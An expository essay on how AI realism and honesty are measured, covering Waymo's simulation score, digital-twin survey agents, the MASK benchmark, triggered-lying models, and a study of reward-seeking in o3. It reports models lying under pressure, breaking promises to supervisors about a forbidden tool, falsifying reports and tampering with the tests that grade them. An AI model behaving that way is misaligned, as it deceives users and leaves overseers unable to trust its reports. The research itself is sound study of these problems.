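Waymo's Sim Agents Challenge, the source of the realism scores for simulated traffic, uses no judges. A simulator receives about one second of a recorded scene and generates 32 versions of the next eight seconds. For features such as speed, acceleration, distance to the nearest road user, collisions and leaving the road, the metric measures how probable the recorded value is, given the simulated ones. The final score is a weighted average of these results, between 0 and 1.

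If a recorded car is travelling at 8 to 9 metres per second and 8 of the 32 simulations put it in that range, the simulator has assigned the true value a probability of about 0.25. The score favours a realistic spread of speeds, because a simulator that always predicted the same speed would score higher whenever it was right but close to zero whenever it was wrong.

Even a perfect simulator can't score 1. If half the drivers at a junction turn left and half turn right, the best possible simulator gives each turn a probability of 0.5. A score of 0.77 is therefore useful only for comparing with other scores on the same scenes, and doesn't mean the traffic is 77% human.

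The score also considers one feature at a time. Suppose half of real drivers brake and stay in their lane when a cyclist wobbles, and the other half keep their speed and move over. If half of the simulated drivers braked and moved over and the other half did neither, their speeds and positions would each have the right distribution, but none of them would drive like a real driver. The score is also poor at detecting rare behaviour, because a car that does something absurd once in 10,000 scenes barely changes the average. It directly measures only the features on its list, and Waymo didn't add red-light violations until 2025, so before then running a red light did not directly lower a simulator's score.

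### Agreement with particular people

A simulated population can be realistic overall even if the individuals in it are not. In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues tested whether language models could match particular people. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. The researchers then gave a language model each transcript and asked it to answer the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire about attitudes, as that person would.

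The agents gave the same answer as the volunteer on about 69% of questions. When the volunteers took the survey again two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers only 81% of the time. The agents' often-quoted accuracy of 85% is 69 divided by 81. This adjustment is reasonable, since an agent can hardly be expected to predict a person's answers better than the person can. But agents given only demographic facts scored 71% on the same adjusted scale, so two hours of interview added about 14 points.

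A larger test in 2025 was less encouraging. In 19 studies with 164 outcomes, Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues compared people with their "digital twins", models given extensive data about each person. The correlation between a person's answers and the twin's averaged about 0.2, and the twins' answers varied less than people's.

The two results are compatible because they measure different things. If 90% of people answer "yes" to a question, a twin that says "yes" for everybody agrees with 90% of them but doesn't distinguish one person from another. Correlation measures how well the twins' answers track differences between people. Both studies rely mostly on what people say in questionnaires, which may differ from what they do.

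### Passing one test and failing another

Suppose each depot clerk randomly starts a search in the left aisle on 60% of days and in the right aisle on 40%. Three assistants search the same depot. The first always starts on the left and walks like a clerk. The second also walks like a clerk, but randomly starts on the left 60% of the time. The third chooses aisles the way the second does, but glides around corners without slowing down.

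| Assistant | Judge who watches one search | Same aisle as a given clerk on a given day | Statistical score for the choice of aisle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left, clerk-like walk | Can't tell | 60% | 0 |
| Left 60% of the time, clerk-like walk | Can't tell | 52% | 0.51 |
| Left 60% of the time, gliding | Spots the machine | 52% | 0.51 |

The 52% agreement is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4. The statistical score is the average log-probability of the clerks' choices, converted back to a probability.

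Always going left gives the best agreement with individuals but the worst match to the group. The best way to predict an unpredictable person is to guess their most common choice every time, which may be one reason the digital twins varied too little. The judge misses this mismatch because it shows up only over many searches. None of these tests measures whether the assistant found the parcel or told the truth about it.

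### Why accuracy is not honesty

Suppose one assistant holds the correct belief for 95% of parcels but gives the opposite of its belief in 10% of its yes-or-no reports. Its reports are right 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 86% of the time. A second assistant holds the correct belief for 80% of parcels and always reports what it believes, so its reports are right 80% of the time. The first assistant scores higher on an accuracy test even though it sometimes lies.

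Real benchmarks have the same flaw. Early language models repeated more popular misconceptions on TruthfulQA as they got larger, but Ren and colleagues note that still larger models have since reversed the trend. These models could have improved only because they know more. To measure honesty, a tester has to compare what a model says with what it believes rather than with the truth.

### Eliciting a belief, then applying pressure

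MASK, the benchmark that Ren and colleagues built for this purpose, has 1,500 examples, of which 500 are private. Each concerns a fact with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The test has four steps:

1. **Apply pressure.** The model receives a request that gives it a reason to state something false. It might be writing for an organisation that would prefer a different figure.
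2. **Elicit the belief.** In separate conversations with no such pressure, the model answers a neutral question about the fact three times. For yes-or-no facts, it also answers two related questions. If the answers conflict, the test records that the model has no belief.
3. **Extract the claims.** Another language model reduces each response to the claim it makes, if it makes one.
4. **Compare.** If S is the claim under pressure and B is the belief, the response counts as a lie when S ≠ B. The honesty score is 1 − P(lie).

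When the benchmark appeared in March 2025, the share of lies among the ten models with published rates ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Ren and colleagues reported that instructing a model to always be honest improved honesty by about 12%, and that adjusting its internal activations improved it by about 14% in some cases.

The honesty score doesn't depend on the true answer, which solves the problem with accuracy tests. But a model can also avoid lying by evading the question, so one that never committed itself to anything would score 100%. No model that Ren and colleagues tested was openly honest in more than 46% of cases, so at least 27 points of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 73.4% honesty score come from responses in which it evaded the question or had no stable belief. Scale Labs' *MASK*, the leaderboard for the private questions, reports that such responses make up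 about 25% to 35% of the total across models, and acknowledges that unclear beliefs raise a model's score.

A deeper limitation is that MASK takes the model's "belief" to be what it says when nobody is pressing it. Suppose the depot assistant has learned to predict what a clerk would say. It says "yes" about the stolen parcel both in the neutral conversation and under pressure, so MASK scores the answer as honest. Because the test only detects models that change their account under pressure, it misses a model that reports what a human would say and gives the same account every time.

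### What the recent scores count

Scores have risen substantially. The best result on Scale Labs' leaderboard is 96.28%. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, lists scores of 95.4% for that model and 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6.

Some of this is surely real improvement, but MASK has also become easier to do well on. The question writers tested their questions on models from 2024, looking for requests that made those models lie, so the questions are tailored to the weaknesses of older models. Most of the questions have also been public since 2025. The automatic grading is imprecise too. Its final verdict matched the researchers' hand labels on 86.4% of 150 examples. That is accurate enough to separate a model that lies in 27% of cases from one that lies in 63%, but a difference of one or two points is much less reliable.

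Developers also disagree about what counts as a lie. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model was less honest on MASK than any Claude model released since Mythos Preview. When instructed to, the model wrote that the moon landing was faked or that aliens had built the pyramids. In its reasoning, it noted that the claims were false and that the request seemed to do little harm. MASK doesn't check whether a response is meant to deceive anyone, because its designers tried to build that intention into the scenarios. Whether a conspiracy story written on request is a lie depends on who will read it and whether they will take it as fact.

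The same model did better in Anthropic's audit of simulated work, where it was less likely than earlier models to falsely claim it had finished a task. The audit would matter more to a company that wanted reliable reports from the depot, while MASK would matter more if the company was worried about employees using the assistant to mislead customers.

xAI, the company behind the Grok models, changed the grading. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports that training the model to be honest reduced lying, and uses MASK to measure it. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique of the company's safety policy, points out that another model, Grok Code Fast 1, had a dishonesty rate of 71.9% although the policy set a limit of 50%. The company's explanation was that it expected people to use that model for programming and not as a general assistant.

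For later models, xAI has used a version of MASK that doesn't count obvious role-play as lying. The *Grok 4.5 Model Card* reports 0.67% dishonesty on this version, and describes the result as a figure to track, not a threshold for release. The *Grok 4.6 Model Card* reports 1.90%. Excluding role-play is defensible, but without scores under both sets of rules, nobody can tell how much of the fall from 71.9% comes from better behaviour. The rise from 0.67% to 1.90% is easier to interpret because the grading was the same.

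### Models trained to answer falsely on cue

Researchers using MASK have to infer what a model believes. Another approach is to train a model to answer falsely under chosen conditions, so that researchers know in advance when it will do so and what the correct answer is. In 2023, Alex Mallen and colleagues used 12 sets of questions, including arithmetic, to fine-tune language models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when "Bob" appeared.

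The researchers used these models to test lie detectors. They trained probes on the models' internal values in Alice's cases and applied them to Bob's. They measured success by how often a randomly chosen true statement scored higher than a randomly chosen false one. The best probe recovered 89% of the gap between the truthful and untruthful cases. For example, if the true statement scored higher 95% of the time for Alice and 15% of the time in the model's own answers for Bob, the probe would raise the 15% to about 86%. It recovered 75% of the gap on questions harder than any in its training.

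So the models still represented the right answers while giving wrong ones, as did the collapsed models that called underivable puzzles derivable. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to read honest answers directly from a network. But Mallen's models learned the right answers first, and then learned a small, artificial habit of giving wrong ones when a particular name appeared. A model that had learned over long training to say what its graders believed might not represent the truth in a form that is as easy to read. A detector that works on models deliberately trained to lie has passed a necessary test, but its performance on models that came to lie through ordinary training is still unknown.

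### Christiano's experiment

In 2021 Christiano proposed an experiment to test whether a model trained to answer honestly when people can check its answers will stay honest when they can't. The experiment uses existing models, and the researchers pretend they can't check some of the answers.

Take a model that has read a great deal of English and French, and suppose its trainers know only English. With a dictionary and a grammar book, they can check its answers about what a French word means or why a sentence is ungrammatical. They can't check its answers about tone, such as whether the writer is angry or sad. The model must have some grasp of tone, because tone helps it predict the next French word. The experiment has three steps:

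1. Fine-tune the model to answer questions about grammar and literal meaning correctly.
2. Ask it about tone, which it has had no training to discuss.
3. Have bilingual people, who took no part in the training, mark the answers.

Christiano wanted only three to five categories of question, even though models generalise better when trained on thousands. The step from questions people can check to questions they can't may happen only once or twice, so an experiment with a thousand similar steps would be too easy.

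Christiano expected this basic version to fail, but thought success would be much more likely if the trainers also penalised answers that were of the wrong kind or contradicted each other. Trainers who can't tell whether an answer about tone is right can still tell whether it is the right kind of answer. If they ask whether the writer is angry or sad, and the model replies with the definition of a word, they can mark it down. They can also ask several related questions and penalise contradictions. With enough of these checks, the model must either answer truthfully or give very convincing made-up answers. Answering truthfully might be easier to learn, since the model already does this for questions about grammar and meaning.

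One critic put the chance of a negative result above 80%. The critic argued that training for plausible answers usually produces plausible answers and might only hide the problem. There are also many possible policies between complete honesty and fluent invention, and the checks don't single out the honest one. The critic had more hope for methods that help people check answers to hard questions, for example by having AI systems break the questions into easier ones, than for honesty generalizing on its own. Christiano replied that a model can stay consistent under any questioning only if it understands what the words mean to people, and that this understanding is most of what it needs to answer honestly.

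Another critic doubted that the result would be interpretable, because correct examples about tone teach a model what people mean by "tone" as well as honesty. Suppose a model trained on such examples gives coherent but wrong answers 10% of the time, and one trained only for plausibility does so 17% of the time. The 7-point difference could reflect bluffing or a vaguer understanding of the question.

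Christiano's own main concern was that honest explanations of French are common on the internet, so a model could succeed by continuing familiar text. No such text exists for questions that nobody can answer. A fairer test would require a model that had learned a game such as StarCraft, without reading anything about it, to explain what was happening in the game.

### What later experiments found

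In 2023, Joshua Clymer and colleagues ran a test of this kind across 69 pairs of training and test conditions. They trained models to judge which of two responses followed an instruction better, then tested them on cases where following the instruction no longer coincided with some other quality. The results were close to what the critics expected. The models often chose responses that resembled ordinary internet text. Methods that used the models' internal numerical values generalised better than standard fine-tuning, but they also failed frequently.

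Other results were better. Also in 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels produced by a much weaker model, which stood in for people supervising a system that knows more than they do. They measured

(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor),

where each term is an accuracy and the ceiling is what GPT-4 achieves with correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap. On standard language tasks, GPT-4 recovered about half. With a further training term that encouraged it to trust its own confident answers over the supervisor's labels, it recovered nearly 80%. When the task was to predict which chat responses people would prefer, it recovered much less.

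In 2024, Peter Hase and colleagues found that models fine-tuned only on easy questions often did about as well on hard questions as models fine-tuned on hard ones. The models trained to admit planted errors about school subjects also gave honest answers well beyond their training questions when they disclosed hidden objectives.

These experiments are evidence against the prediction that honesty wouldn't generalise at all, but weaker evidence against what the critics mostly meant, which is that it wouldn't generalise completely. Burns and colleagues' student models still missed at least a fifth of the available improvement on the language tasks, and much more of it when predicting which chat responses people would prefer. Christiano's concern also applies to nearly all of this work, because people know the answers to the "hard" questions and have written about them. The experiments show that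 a model can answer correctly despite a weak teacher's mistakes when it has already learned the correct answers from its training text, but they provide little evidence about questions that no person has answered.

### Teaching a model what its grader wants

Generalisation tests show that an answer was right, but not what made the model give it. A model that serves its users and a model that serves its grader behave identically as long as the grader rewards what users want. Axel Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI separated the two in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what a model believes about its grader. The method works as follows:

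1. Generate thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and training manuals. In one collection, the automatic grader prefers one style of programming and users prefer the opposite style. In a matching collection, the preferences are swapped.
2. Fine-tune one copy of the model on each collection. The documents describe only what each party wants, and never show a model acting on it, so there is no behaviour to imitate.
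3. Give both copies the same programming tasks, without mentioning anyone's preferences, and count how often each copy uses the style.

If R is the rate at which a copy uses a style f, the result is

Δ = logit R(grader wants f, users don't) − logit R(users want f, grader doesn't),

where logit r = ln[r/(1 − r)]. A positive Δ means that the model sides with its grader.

The researchers did not state the preferences in the prompt because capable models often recognised this as a test. Some chose the users' style because they reasoned that a grader would reward it. The documents also had to describe conflicting preferences for the two parties, because when they described only one party's wishes, models tended to assume that everyone else wanted the same thing.

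To validate the method, the team trained three versions of an open model, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the developer's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, however, the version trained to please users seemed to lean slightly towards the grader. A small gap therefore isn't strong evidence, and the method is more reliable for comparing versions of one model.

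The main experiment made that comparison with four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of an RL run that included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of programming tasks, the later versions sided more with the grader, whether it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. The gap changed much less when the documents described a conflict between two of those alternatives to the grader.

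The researchers then studied honesty instead of programming style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then received a task it could finish only with that tool.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise: grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Broke its promise: grader rewards honesty, leadership wants tasks finished | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
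| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 2 |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 68 |

The late version had already broken its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so learning that the grader rewarded finishing changed little. When the model instead believed that the grader would reward keeping the promise, the rate fell to 9%, which shows that it was able to keep it. The model showed a similar pattern in a task that tempted it to falsify official reports.

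The researchers' explanation is that working out what the grader rewards helps in almost every environment, so varied training favors it as it would any general strategy. This is a hypothesis, because the experiment shows the change over training but does not isolate its cause.

Later versions might instead have become better at recalling the documents. If the early version favoured the grader just as strongly but remembered the documents in only a few tasks, its gap would be smaller. The small changes in the gaps between the other parties are only partial evidence against this, because better recall wouldn't widen a gap between two parties the model treats equally. The researchers checked this and several other explanations and concluded that none adequately accounted for the rise.

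A further check used two open models that Redwood Research had trained by RL on programming tasks. Both had learned to tamper with the tests that graded them. In one comparison of programming styles, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 percentage points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the figures were 15 and 2. The documents never mentioned tampering with tests, so the cheating models had apparently learned something broader than how to tamper with them.

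A negative result would be harder to interpret, because a developer couldn't easily tell whether a new model that showed no gap was indifferent to its grader or just hadn't learned from the documents. The team had to revise its documents and training recipe many times before the new beliefs reliably affected behaviour, and even then the models often failed to recall them in more complicated tasks.
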